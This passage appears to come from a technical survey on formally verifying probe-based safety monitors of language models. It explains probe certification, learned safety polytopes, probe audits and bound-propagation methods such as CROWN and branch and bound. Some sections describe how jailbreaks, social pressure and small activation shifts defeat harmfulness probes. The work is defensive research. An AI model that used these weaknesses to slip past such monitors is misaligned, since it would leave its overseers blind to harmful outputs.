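Σᵢ max(aᵢ − cᵢ, 0, cᵢ − bᵢ)²,

and a value above r² proves the claim.

Boxes and balls can miss part of the concept they are meant to flag. If a developer draws boxes around known harmful prompts, as Kezins and colleagues did, a new kind of harmful prompt may fall outside all of them. A half-space extends indefinitely, so it also flags activations more extreme than any in the examples. A small region can be easy to certify simply because it leaves out much of the concept.

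### Learned safety polytopes

Chen and colleagues trained safe polytopes for three language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Their training loss requires each safe example to lie inside every face by some margin, while an unsafe example only has to lie outside the one face the algorithm assigns to it. With enough faces, individual faces can specialise in different topics. One responded mainly to text about kidnapping and another to text about bullying, although nobody had given the polytope category labels.

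Adding faces to the polytope improved accuracy at first. On the Ministral model, average accuracy over the BeaverTails categories rose from 76.8% with one face to 82.5% with 40, so the extra 5.7 points would require 39 more maximisations. In a separate test on attack prompts, polytopes classified 84 to 91% of examples correctly, depending on the model, while ordinary neural networks of similar size classified 88 to 97% correctly.

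Uehara and colleagues needed far fewer faces. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses each activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. They then clustered unsafe examples by these features and used the clusters as starting points for the faces. Two faces worked best for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies from 95 to 99%. Results were less consistent on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, where two faces reached 83.3% accuracy in the child-abuse category, compared with 93.1% for five faces that started from random directions.

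They also tried flagging the inside of a cone. Ordinary training sometimes widened the cone until it became a half-space, so they trained its axis and angle in separate stages. The best cones averaged 96.7% accuracy, about the same as regions with two flat faces, so the extra complexity is hard to justify on accuracy alone. *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns safe sets with nonlinear boundaries.

Both methods apply a linear map and a ReLU to the activation before testing the faces. The safe set is a polytope in the new features, but in the original activation space its boundary can bend and the set need not be convex. A verifier can handle this by treating the linear map and ReLU as one more layer of the network, but it must then bound that layer too.

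Chen and colleagues built their polytope to change the model's behaviour. When an activation leaves the safe set during generation, their algorithm moves it back. On Llama 2, this cut the average success rate of nine kinds of attack from 12.92% to 0.26%. Enforcing the constraint this way could in principle replace the proof, but their algorithm takes only a few approximate steps, so it doesn't guarantee that the corrected activation is inside the polytope. Under many attacks, the correction also made Ministral's output incoherent.

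### Earlier work on image networks

The idea of using a learned concept in a proof is older than current language models. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020) studied a network from Audi that takes camera images and suggests where a car should drive next. Cheng, Huang and colleagues wanted to prove claims such as "if the road bends sharply to the right, the network never suggests steering sharply to the left". Nobody can define a bend in the road as a constraint on millions of pixels, so they trained a small classifier on a late layer to recognise one. They then checked whether any activation at that layer could both satisfy the classifier and lead to a dangerous output.

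In their method, the learned classifier selects the inputs of interest, and the unsafe behavior to rule out is in the network's output. In a certificate for a probe, the learned classifier instead defines the region to avoid. Both use a classifier in place of a formal definition that nobody can write.

Cheng and colleagues also had to restrict the input set, because allowing all possible pixel values gave counterexamples that looked nothing like a road. They recorded each neuron's smallest and largest values on training images and assumed that new activations would stay within those ranges. The proof holds only under this assumption, so a monitor in the car has to raise a warning if an activation falls outside its range. The resulting boxes were often too loose, and recording the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons helped. In the earlier example of a diagonal line inside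 a square, the same fix would recover the line exactly.

These methods proved that the network would not suggest steering far left when the road bends right, but could not prove that it would never suggest going straight. For some concepts, such as traffic in the next lane, a classifier on the late layers did little better than chance, perhaps because the network had discarded information it didn't need for steering.

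Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, found a way to define concepts without labelled images. They used CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into one space, and took the average embedding of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" as the direction for "metallic". A learned linear map, plus a constant, carried activations from a separate image classifier into CLIP's space. Their specifications compare two concepts, for example requiring that any image classified as a truck be closer in angle to "wheels" than to "ears". Angles are normally awkward for a verifier, but the length of the activation z cancels. If q₁ and q₂ are the two concept directions, scaled to length 1, the requirement becomes

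z·(q₁ − q₂) > 0,

which is a half-space.

Each check took at most a few seconds, partly because the proof started from boxes around recorded activations and covered only the classifier's last layer. The properties held only in small regions, and some of the boxes with no violations contained a single image. The map into CLIP's space was also imperfect. In one case, CLIP correctly classified an image as a plane but classified its mapped activation as a ship.

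In the position paper *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose searching for violations of rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign", using linear probes to detect "red" and "octagonal". They object that Mangal and colleagues rely on one layer, although simple visual concepts may fade in later layers. They also point out that an attack can break a rule by fooling the probe, for instance if the probe still outputs "red" after the sign has turned grey. Such a counterexample would show a fault in the specification, but not necessarily in the classifier's own decision.

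### Whether the probe tracks the concept

Cheng and colleagues account for a probe's mistakes with γ, the probability that an input has the concept but the classifier fails to detect it. Their proof covers only inputs that the classifier detects, so it supports the intended claim with probability at most 1 − γ. In the invented example above, if harmful and benign prompts are equally common, γ is about 8% at a threshold of 2 and 25% at a threshold of 3. Certifying that no input in X reaches the flagged region doesn't reduce γ, because X can still contain harmful prompts that the probe misses.

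Estimating γ requires a clear idea of what the probe should detect. Li and colleagues audited probes on instruction-tuned models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Mistral and Gemma 3), with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Across five scenarios, they framed a request as a test or as real use, gave the model a persona, added a jailbreak template, applied social pressure over several turns, or mixed languages. Their eleven checks, which they call gates, specify the evidence needed for different claims about a probe.

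| Gate | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examples represent the concept | Partial: 4 of 22 checks failed |
| Layer | Middle-to-late layer, with sensitivity reported | Pass |
| Shortcut | Rewording lowers AUROC by less than 15 points | Pass: 0.7 points |
| Transfer | AUROC of at least 0.75 on unseen kinds of harm | Pass |
| Length control | Score doesn't merely reflect text length | Partial |
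| Natural distribution | AUROC of at least 0.70 on real conversations | Partial: passed the 4 of 8 datasets that ran |
| Input only | Beats a probe on raw embeddings by 10 points | Pass in most cases |
| Permutation | Training on shuffled labels gives about 0.5 | Pass |
| Obfuscation | Report the effect of an attack on activations | No pass mark |
| Triangulation | Three ways of intervening on activations agree | Fail in all four families |
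| Specificity | Removing the direction preserves other abilities | Llama passed, Qwen3 failed, two untested |

The first eight gates concern prediction, and the last two concern whether the probe's direction plays a causal role in the model. The auditors chose the numerical cut-offs themselves.

The scenarios show that a weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is. When requests were framed as tests, probes beat a text-based baseline by 0.385 AUROC on average, but that baseline was only a list of 16 patterns for spotting refusals. Against the best language-model judge for each task, probes led by only 0.018 at detecting harmful requests and trailed by 0.010 at predicting harmful responses. With personas, probes beat their baseline, but response length alone predicted the labels better than the probes did in three of the four families. Probes roughly tied with the baselines on jailbreaks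 and did worse than them under social pressure and with mixed languages.

Harmful requests and harmful responses are different concepts, because a model can recognise a harmful request and refuse it. In one example, a user asked Llama for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declined. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests correctly gave the prompt a high score, 0.998, and a second probe, trained to predict harmful responses, correctly gave it a low one, 0.069.

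The second probe, from a follow-up study, was a linear probe that read the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the response would be harmful. It reached an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama, and between 0.889 and 0.938 on the other three models. To prevent the probe from memorising requests, Li and colleagues kept all copies of a request together in either the training or the test data of each split.

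A probe can get part of such a score by recognising harmful requests. Half of the 1,000 prompts were harmful, and Llama gave 49 harmful responses. If all 49 came from harmful requests, a probe that separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly but could not predict which ones Llama would refuse would still score about 0.76. The AUROC within harmful requests is therefore more informative, and it was 0.973 on Llama but only 0.810 on Mistral. The Llama result is good evidence that a prompt's activations can predict the response, although it rests on few harmful responses and on labels from language-model judges that no human checked.

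So a certificate for the request probe would not show that the model's responses are harmless, or vice versa. A developer has to decide which of the two matters before fitting w.

Li and colleagues also attacked older probes by changing the activations directly. The attacked score combined a harmfulness probe with a refusal probe. Changes one-tenth the length of the activation vector lowered its AUROC to 0.002 or below in ten tests, almost completely reversing the ranking. The AUROC had averaged only about 0.51 on the same examples before the attack, so the score was already close to chance. The experiment shows how far a small movement in activation space can shift a score, but not whether any prompt can produce that movement.

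## Bounding the probe score through a network

Once a developer has chosen the inputs and the flagged region, the remaining step is to compute an upper bound U on the probe's score. The algorithms are easiest to follow on a plain ReLU network, which alternates linear steps with ReLUs and has no attention or layer normalisation. The probe is again the last layer. LeCates and Wu (2026) describe a bounding program that handles linear specifications the same way in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

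One small example is enough to compare the methods. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The network computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

applies a ReLU to each, and the probe adds the results:

s = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

The highest score is 2, at the input (1, 1). This is below the threshold of 2.5, so no input is flagged. We want an algorithm to prove this.

### Intervals

Interval propagation tracks the smallest and largest possible value of each number in the network. For a weighted sum, the upper limit uses the largest value of each input with a positive weight and the smallest value of each input with a negative weight. Here z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so their ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2]. The score is therefore at most 4, and the result is "undecided".

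The bound is loose because z₁ and z₂ can't both equal 2. That would require x₁ = 2, which is outside the input set. Intervals lose this relationship between z₁ and z₂, as they did between the coordinates of the diagonal segment inside the square.

Intervals are still useful as a fast first pass. A ReLU whose input range doesn't cross zero is called stable. It either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero, so a verifier can treat it as exactly linear. If x₁ were at least 0.5 and x₂ stayed between −0.5 and 0.5, both ReLUs would be stable and the score would be exactly 2x₁. Only unstable ReLUs need the approximations below, and both are unstable on the full input set.

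Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that training can make a network's interval bounds tight, although the bounds can be weak for networks in general. This does not help someone who has to certify an existing model.

### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

A better method keeps the score as a formula in the inputs for as long as possible. The ReLUs are the only obstacle, so we enclose each unstable one between two straight lines. If its input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

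αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With l = −2 and u = 2 it is z/2 + 1, so

s ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancelled, which could not happen with intervals. The bound has improved from 4 to 3, but it is still above 2.5.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced this method, called CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. DeepPoly is an equivalent method. In a deeper network, the calculation runs backwards from the probe, a process called back-substitution:

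1. Write the score as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU by its upper line if its weight in the sum is positive and by its lower line if the weight is negative. (A negative weight reverses the inequality.)
3. Substitute the linear step that produced the ReLU inputs. This is exact.
4. Repeat until only the inputs remain.

The result has the form s ≤ a·x + c. If each input can move by at most ε from a central point x₀, the maximum of the right-hand side is

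a·x₀ + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …) + c.

In the example, a = (1, 0), c = 2, x₀ = (0, 0) and ε = 1, which gives 3 again.

The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier needs a range for every unstable ReLU before it can bound the score. It computes each range by treating the ReLU's input as the final output and running the same procedure on the layers before it. Errors accumulate because a loose range in an early layer puts the lines further apart, which loosens the ranges in later layers.

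Zhang and colleagues designed CROWN to handle smooth activation functions too, using tangents and chords as the two bounding lines. This matters because most language models don't use ReLUs.

### Choosing the slopes

The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, choose α by gradient descent, a method now called α-CROWN. Every α in this range gives a correct bound, so the search can stop at any time.

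Slopes can't help with the running example, because both ReLUs have positive weights and only the upper lines are used. They do matter for a probe that scores ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), which also has a true maximum of 2. Its bound is

z₁/2 + 1 − αz₂ = (½ − α)x₁ + (½ + α)x₂ + 1.

With slope α = 1 the largest value is 3, and with any α up to ½ it is 2. At a threshold of 2.5, this probe therefore gets a certificate with the smaller slopes but not with α = 1.

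Xu and colleagues also adjust the slopes used to compute the intermediate ranges. This can give tighter bounds than a linear-programming solver, which finds the best possible bounds only for ranges computed in advance.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes a set of activations with a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, g₂, … called generators. It contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, with each β between −1 and 1.

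A linear step maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope by transforming its centre and generators. In the example, x₁ and x₂ serve as β₁ and β₂. The pair (z₁, z₂) has generators (1, 1) and (1, −1), which form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Intervals would replace the diamond with a square of twice the area. For a probe that adds z₁ and z₂, the zonotope gives the exact maximum of 2, while intervals give 4.

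At an unstable ReLU, the zonotope method uses two parallel lines and adds a new variable for the position between them. Here ReLU(z₁) becomes z₁/2 + ½ + e₁/2, where e₁ can be anything from −1 to 1, and z₂ gets a similar variable e₂. Then

s = x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2,

which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound is the same as CROWN's. The lower bound of −1 is worse, since CROWN with α = 0 gives the correct minimum of 0. The requirement that the lines be parallel causes the difference, and Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, credit the better results of CROWN and DeepPoly to dropping it.

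### The single-neuron barrier

CROWN, α-CROWN and zonotopes all give 3 for the running example, and no refinement of the same idea can do better. Suppose we write a₁ and a₂ for the two ReLU outputs and require only that

aᵢ ≥ 0, aᵢ ≥ zᵢ and aᵢ ≤ zᵢ/2 + 1.

These three conditions describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over [−2, 2]. Maximising a₁ + a₂ under them is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve exactly and quickly. The maximum is 3, reached for instance at x = (1, 0) with a₁ = a₂ = 1.5. The real ReLU outputs at that point are both 1, but each triangle allows up to 1.5.

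Salman and colleagues showed that this limit, which they call a convex relaxation barrier, applies to every method that encloses each ReLU separately over its input range. It also applies to a family of methods that start from the dual problem, in which one searches for the best multipliers on the network's equations.

To measure how much the barrier matters, they spent more than 22 years of processor time solving the best possible relaxation for image classifiers. One was a small handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist attacks, tested against changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel. Attacks showed that its worst-case error rate was at least 15.9%. A fast method proved that the rate was at most 71.3%, and the best possible relaxation lowered this bound to 61.6%, closing less than a fifth of the gap. For a network of the same size trained to be easy to verify, the two methods gave upper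 bounds of 18.3% and 17.2%, close to the true value of 14.5%. The barrier is therefore a serious problem for only some networks, but a language model that nobody trained for verification is more likely to be one of them.

There are ways past it. One is to enclose several ReLUs together. In the example, the smallest convex set containing both ReLUs' behaviour has a maximum score of exactly 2. Another is to describe a single ReLU more precisely, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) proposes. The triangle uses only the total z₁ = x₁ + x₂, but we can also use the limits on x₁ and x₂ individually:

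ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂.

If the ReLU is off, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0. If it is on, the inequality reduces to x₁ ≤ 1. By the same argument, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives s ≤ 2, which certifies the example immediately. The method doesn't always work this well, because a neuron with many inputs has an enormous number of such inequalities. An algorithm has to pick out the useful ones, and each still describes only one neuron.

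### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes the approximation one ReLU at a time. It splits the inputs into those for which a chosen ReLU is on and those for which it is off, so that the ReLU is linear in each part, or branch. If the upper bound for a branch is below the threshold, the algorithm closes the branch. Otherwise, it splits the branch again.

| Branch | Upper bound on s | Largest value | Result |
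|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | x₁ + 2 | 3 | Split on z₁ |
| z₁ < 0 | z₂/2 + 1 = (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | Closed |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | 3 | Split on z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | z₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 2 | Closed |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ | 2 | Closed |

The branch with z₁ < 0 closes after one split. The bound on the other branch stays at 3 because it is largest at (1, 1), where z₂ = 0 and the line z₂/2 + 1 is furthest above the ReLU. Splitting on z₂ closes both remaining parts. Every input is now in a closed branch with a bound of 2, which certifies the claim. The bound is exact because (1, 1) scores 2.

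A good bound should use each branch's condition, such as z₁ ≥ 0, but ordinary back-substitution ignores it and maximises over all inputs. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes the condition by adding a multiple of it to the bound. On the branch z₁ ≥ 0, βz₁ is never negative when β ≥ 0, so adding it to an upper bound keeps the bound valid. The algorithm then searches for the β that gives the smallest upper bound.

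In the running example, the best choice is β = 0 because the worst point already lies in the branch. Suppose another score had the upper bound −x₁ − x₂/2 on this branch. The maximum of this bound over the whole square is 1.5, at (−1, −1), which is outside the branch. Adding ¾z₁ changes the bound to −x₁/4 + x₂/4, whose maximum over the square is 0.5, the same as the original bound's maximum on the branch.

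The multipliers also expose branches that contain no inputs at all. Suppose the network had a third ReLU with input z₃ = x₁ − ½. No input satisfies z₁ < 0, z₂ < 0 and z₃ ≥ 0, because the first two conditions force x₁ to be negative. An algorithm that ignores the conditions may never close this branch. Xu and colleagues had to call a linear-programming solver to detect such cases. With multipliers, we can add

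−βz₁ − βz₂ + 2βz₃ = −β,

so increasing β lowers the bound as far as we like and the branch closes. Wang and colleagues proved that their method, combined with branch and bound, is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

Their method also computes each bound quickly on graphics processors. In one comparison, checking many branches quickly worked better than spending longer on each. On a set of 100 problems about a small image classifier, the method examined about 208,000 branches per problem on average, took 118 seconds, and timed out on 3% of the problems. An older method that solved a linear program for each branch examined about 1,000 in 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36%.

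Splitting can let a verifier certify many more inputs. On an attack-resistant digit classifier, CROWN alone certified 1% of the test images, while Wang and colleagues' method certified 70.5%. Attacks succeeded on another 23.5%, which left about 6% undecided. If a user stops the search early, the largest bound among the open and closed branches is still a correct upper bound.

A verifier can split the inputs directly instead, for example by cutting the range of x₁ in half. This is simpler, but the cuts may not line up with the places where ReLUs switch on and off. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, describe a network that computes the larger of two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The output never exceeds 1, but repeatedly halving one input's range never proves this, because the ReLU stays unstable in one of the pieces. A single diagonal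 cut where the inputs are equal is enough to prove it. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, such cuts reduced the number of splits by up to two orders of magnitude.

### Exact solvers

Instead of writing a special search, one can translate the network into a form that an existing solver accepts. Mixed-integer programming allows linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give the usual translation. For a ReLU with input z between −2 and 2 and output a, it introduces an extra variable r and a switch δ that must be 0 or 1:

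a − r = z, a ≥ 0, r ≥ 0, a ≤ 2(1 − δ), r ≤ 2δ.

If δ = 0, then r = 0 and a = z, so the ReLU is on. If δ = 1, then a = 0 and the ReLU is off. Solvers usually begin by letting δ take fractional values. Adding the last two constraints then gives a + r ≤ 2, and substituting r = a − z gives a ≤ z/2 + 1. This is CROWN's upper line, so the solver starts from the same bound of 3 and has to branch on the switches to improve it.

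The constant 2 in these constraints must be at least as large as any value z can take. Sälzer and Lange point out that such a constant is guaranteed to exist only if the inputs are bounded, so the translation isn't always possible when an attacker can choose embeddings of any size.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) developed this approach for image classifiers. Salman and colleagues ran its code with a limit of one hour per problem. The code finished in time on the digit-recognition networks trained to be verifiable, but not always on the others.

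Another option is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has any solution. We use it to search for an input with a score of at least 2.5, and a result of "no solution" is the certificate.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver of this kind. The solver gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the correct value for that input. In the running example, it might try x = (1, 0) with both ReLU outputs at 1.25. The outputs total 2.5, but each should be 1. If the solver corrects the first output to 1, the second has to rise to 1.5 to keep the total at 2.5. That requires x₂ = −0.5, which lowers z₁ to 0.5 and makes the first output wrong again. When repairs to a ReLU keep failing, the solver splits on whether it is on or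 off, as in branch and bound. Splitting only when necessary saves a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues report that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs in the aircraft networks they tested, which had 300 each.

### Why the number of cases can explode

A network with n unstable ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for n = 300. Most searches close most branches early, but networks on which they can't are easy to construct.

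Suppose a network contains k separate copies of the running example, each with its own two inputs, and the probe adds their scores. The true maximum is 2k, and we set the threshold at 2k + ½. As the table above showed, each copy contributes 3 to the bound until the search has made all the splits that copy needs, and 2 afterwards. A branch closes only when every copy contributes 2, because a single contribution of 3 brings the total to at least 2k + 1, which is above the threshold. The search divides each copy's inputs into three parts, so it ends with 3ᵏ closed branches, whatever order it splits in. Ten copies need 59,049 branches and twenty need about 3.5 billion. Because the copies are independent, bounding each one separately and adding the results avoids this growth.

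A better algorithm would handle this network, but there is good reason to think none can handle every network quickly. Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in the proof.

One half of the result is that a proposed solution is easy to check. Katz and colleagues took the solution to be the input itself but didn't show that a reasonable number of digits is always enough to write it down. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Given the list, the network is linear, and a linear program finds a suitable input or shows that there is none for that list. The problem therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, however many inputs the network has.

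The other half is that the problem is as hard as 3-SAT, a standard hard puzzle. Its variables are true or false, and each of its clauses names three conditions, such as "p is true or q is false or r is true", at least one of which must hold. The question is whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses. A simplified version of the construction fits the probe setting directly. Give each variable an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. Use x for the condition "p is true" and 1 − x for "p is false". For each clause with conditions c₁, c₂ and c₃, add

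1 − ReLU(1 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃)

to the score. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. An input of one half could cheat by making a condition partly true, so for each variable we also add

ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x),

which reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1. With m clauses and n variables, the score can reach m + n/2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast algorithm for certifying linear probes would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

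The problem is hard even for this network, which has only one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange prove that it remains hard when the weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). Like the hardness results for prompts, these are worst-case results, and the problem can be much easier for a small input set on which most of the ReLUs are stable.

### Working backwards from the flagged region

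The methods so far bound the score on all inputs, although many inputs may have scores far from the threshold. A verifier can instead start from the flagged region and work backward to find which inputs might reach it.

In the running example, the first linear bound was s ≤ x₁ + 2. A flagged input needs s ≥ 2.5, so it must have x₁ ≥ 0.5. The bound has already proved that every other input is safe, and we can discard them. On what remains, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, and both z₁ and z₂ lie between −0.5 and 2. The upper line for each ReLU becomes 0.8z + 0.4, which gives

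s ≤ 0.8(z₁ + z₂) + 0.8 = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

The bound of 2.4 is below 2.5, so the claim is certified without any splitting. This bound covers only the remaining inputs, but the discarded inputs are proven to score below 2.5.

The step can be repeated. At a threshold of 2.2, the first bound leaves only x₁ ≥ 0.2, where the new bound is about 2.57. That bound leaves x₁ ≥ 0.74, where the bound is 2.23, and repeating the step again leaves x₁ ≥ 0.983, where the bound is 2.02. This is below the threshold, which completes the proof.

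Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, developed a method that does this with zonotopes. A zonotope's variables keep their meaning as it passes through the network, so the score in the example is still a formula in x₁:

s = x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2.

The error variables can add at most 1, so s ≥ 2.5 requires x₁ ≥ 0.5, as before. The calculation needs only matrix operations, so it runs well on graphics processors. If the result is still undecided, the algorithm splits the input set and refines each part.

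The same formula gives a candidate counterexample. The algorithm picks the variable values that give the highest score in the zonotope and runs the real network on the corresponding input. In the example, that input is (1, 0), which scores 2 and so isn't flagged.

Koller and colleagues compared their tool with and without refinement. Refinement reduced the average number of subproblems from about 1,611 to 652 on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and from about 4,402 to 1,529 on sentence-classification networks. Each round took longer, but the longest running times still fell by 54% and 38%, respectively. The complete tool solved 89.2% of the sentence problems, compared with 100% for the leading verifier built on Wang and colleagues' method, so refinement doesn't replace good bounds.

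Refinement can discard an input only if the current bound puts that input's score below the threshold. If the bound is so loose that it exceeds the threshold everywhere, refinement can't discard anything until the verifier splits the inputs or finds a tighter relaxation.

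## Bounding attention and layer normalisation

Bound propagation works best when each nonlinear operation acts on a single number, as a ReLU does. In a transformer, attention also multiplies varying numbers by each other and divides by sums of them, and layer normalisation adds another division.

Each attention part contains several heads that work side by side. A head turns the vector at its own position into a query q, and turns each token vector it reads into a key kⱼ and a value vector, all by linear maps. It then computes an attention score and a weight for each token:

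sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√dₖ and aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)),

where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. The function that turns attention scores into weights is called softmax. The head's output is the average of the value vectors under these weights, after one more linear map. For a linear probe w, only the part of the output along w matters. If cⱼ is what token j would add to the probe score with all the attention on it, the head adds

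a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ.

The residual stream is a sum, so the probe score is the sum of these contributions and those of the feed-forward layers and the embedding. Bounding the score requires bounding each contribution separately or, preferably, all of them jointly.

### Weights that must sum to one

Suppose a head reads three tokens with c = (3, 2, 0), and each attention score can be anything from −1 to 1. A token's weight is largest when its own score is 1 and the others are −1, which gives e/(e + 2/e) = 0.787. The smallest possible weight is 0.063. A verifier that uses only these two limits for each weight will multiply both 3 and 2 by 0.787 and get an upper bound of 3.93. A weighted average of 3, 2 and 0 can't exceed 3, but this bound is higher because it uses weights that add up to more than 1.6 instead of 1.

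| What the verifier keeps | Weights at the maximum | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A separate range for each weight | 0.787, 0.787, any | 3.93 |
| The ranges, and that the weights sum to one | 0.787, 0.150, 0.063 | 2.66 |
| The ranges of the attention scores themselves | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | 2.57 |

Requiring the weights to sum to 1 removes most of the error, but not all. If the first weight is 0.787, both other attention scores must be −1, so the other two weights are equal and the weights in the second row can't occur.

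*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) shows how to compute the last row exactly for any number of tokens. Raising sⱼ changes the weighted average at a rate of aⱼ times cⱼ minus the current average. The average is therefore largest when tokens with c above it have their attention scores at the upper limit and tokens with c below it have theirs at the lower limit. After sorting the tokens by c, we only have to try each place to divide the list between the two groups. For the three tokens, this gives four candidates, 1.67, 2.57, 2.34 and 1.67, so the maximum is 2.57. No tighter bound is possible from the same information, because some attention scores within the ranges produce 2.57.

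The improvement can be large when softmax is the main source of looseness. Rezazadeh and Davoodi trained small attention models to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with each image split into 16 patches as tokens. With changes of up to 0.03 to each pixel, CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images and their method certified 77.8%. They also tested a model with a feed-forward part, which classified pictures of clothing with 70.8% accuracy. There, the certified share of all test images rose only from 5.6% to 14.0% with pixel changes of up to 0.02. Optimising CROWN's slopes sometimes worked better than handling softmax exactly. In one test on a block with a residual connection, α-CROWN certified 41.0% of cases and their method certified 33.7%.

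In a tiny example with one attention row, solving softmax exactly still left a gap of 0.205. Of this, 0.157 came from bounding the tokens' values separately from their attention scores, even though a token's value and score are linked because both depend on that token.

A two-token head adapted from a proof in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows the effect. The second token is fixed, with an attention score of 0 and c₂ = 0. The first token can move along a line on which its attention score rises from −0.25 to 0.25 while c₁ falls from 2 to 0. The head's output is highest when c₁ = 2, where the first token's weight is 0.438 and the output is 0.876. A verifier that keeps separate ranges for the weight and c₁ pairs c₁ = 2 with the largest weight, 0.562, and gets a bound of 1.124. It can't get a tighter bound from those ranges alone, because another head could have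 the same ranges with no link between them, and its true maximum would be 1.124.

### Multiplying a query by a key

The ranges of the attention scores have to come from somewhere. Each attention score is a sum of products of a query entry and a key entry, and both entries can vary. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, then (1 + x)(1 − y) and (1 − x)(1 + y) are never negative, and multiplying them out gives

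xy ≤ 1 + x − y and xy ≤ 1 − x + y.

These two planes lie above the surface z = xy, so each is a valid linear upper bound, but neither is close to the surface everywhere. For example, at x = 1 and y = −1, the first plane is at 3 while the product is −1.

Shi and colleagues used planes of this kind in 2020 in the first method for verifying transformers, according to *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). In 2021 Bonaert and colleagues introduced a zonotope-based verifier that was notably more efficient but did not give better verification results. The 2020 method always uses the same one of the two planes, and two papers from 2026 improve on it by letting the plane tilt.

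Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from the fact that the smaller of two numbers A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B). The lower of the two planes is the best bound at every point, but it has a crease in it, so it isn't linear. Writing it with a ReLU turns the crease into a problem that verifiers already know how to handle. Replacing the ReLU by the line α(A − B), with α between 0 and 1, gives

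xy ≤ (1 − α)(1 + x − y) + α(1 − x + y).

The 2020 method corresponds to α = 0. The best α depends on how the network uses the product xy. If it uses xy alone, α = ½ gives the exact bound of 1, while α = 0 gives 3. If it adds x − y to the product, the true maximum is still 1, but now α = 1 gives the exact bound and α = ½ gives 3. So it makes sense to choose each α by gradient descent on the final bound, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs.

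Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested this on ten models that classify the sentiment of reviews, with 140 problems per model. Each problem let the embedding of one word move, and the verifier searched for the largest distance it could certify. On one-layer models, the optimised planes did about as well as the fixed planes or slightly better. On six-layer models, they certified distances up to 3.6 times as large. A quick rule that picks α = 0 or α = 1 for each product certified distances up to 1.8 times as large, but sometimes did worse than the fixed planes. The optimised planes did worse on only one problem. The gain would be expected to grow with depth, since looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

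Huang and colleagues arrived at the same mixtures of two planes and also tried a curved bound. For x and y between −1 and 1 it is

xy ≤ 1 − (x − y)²/2.

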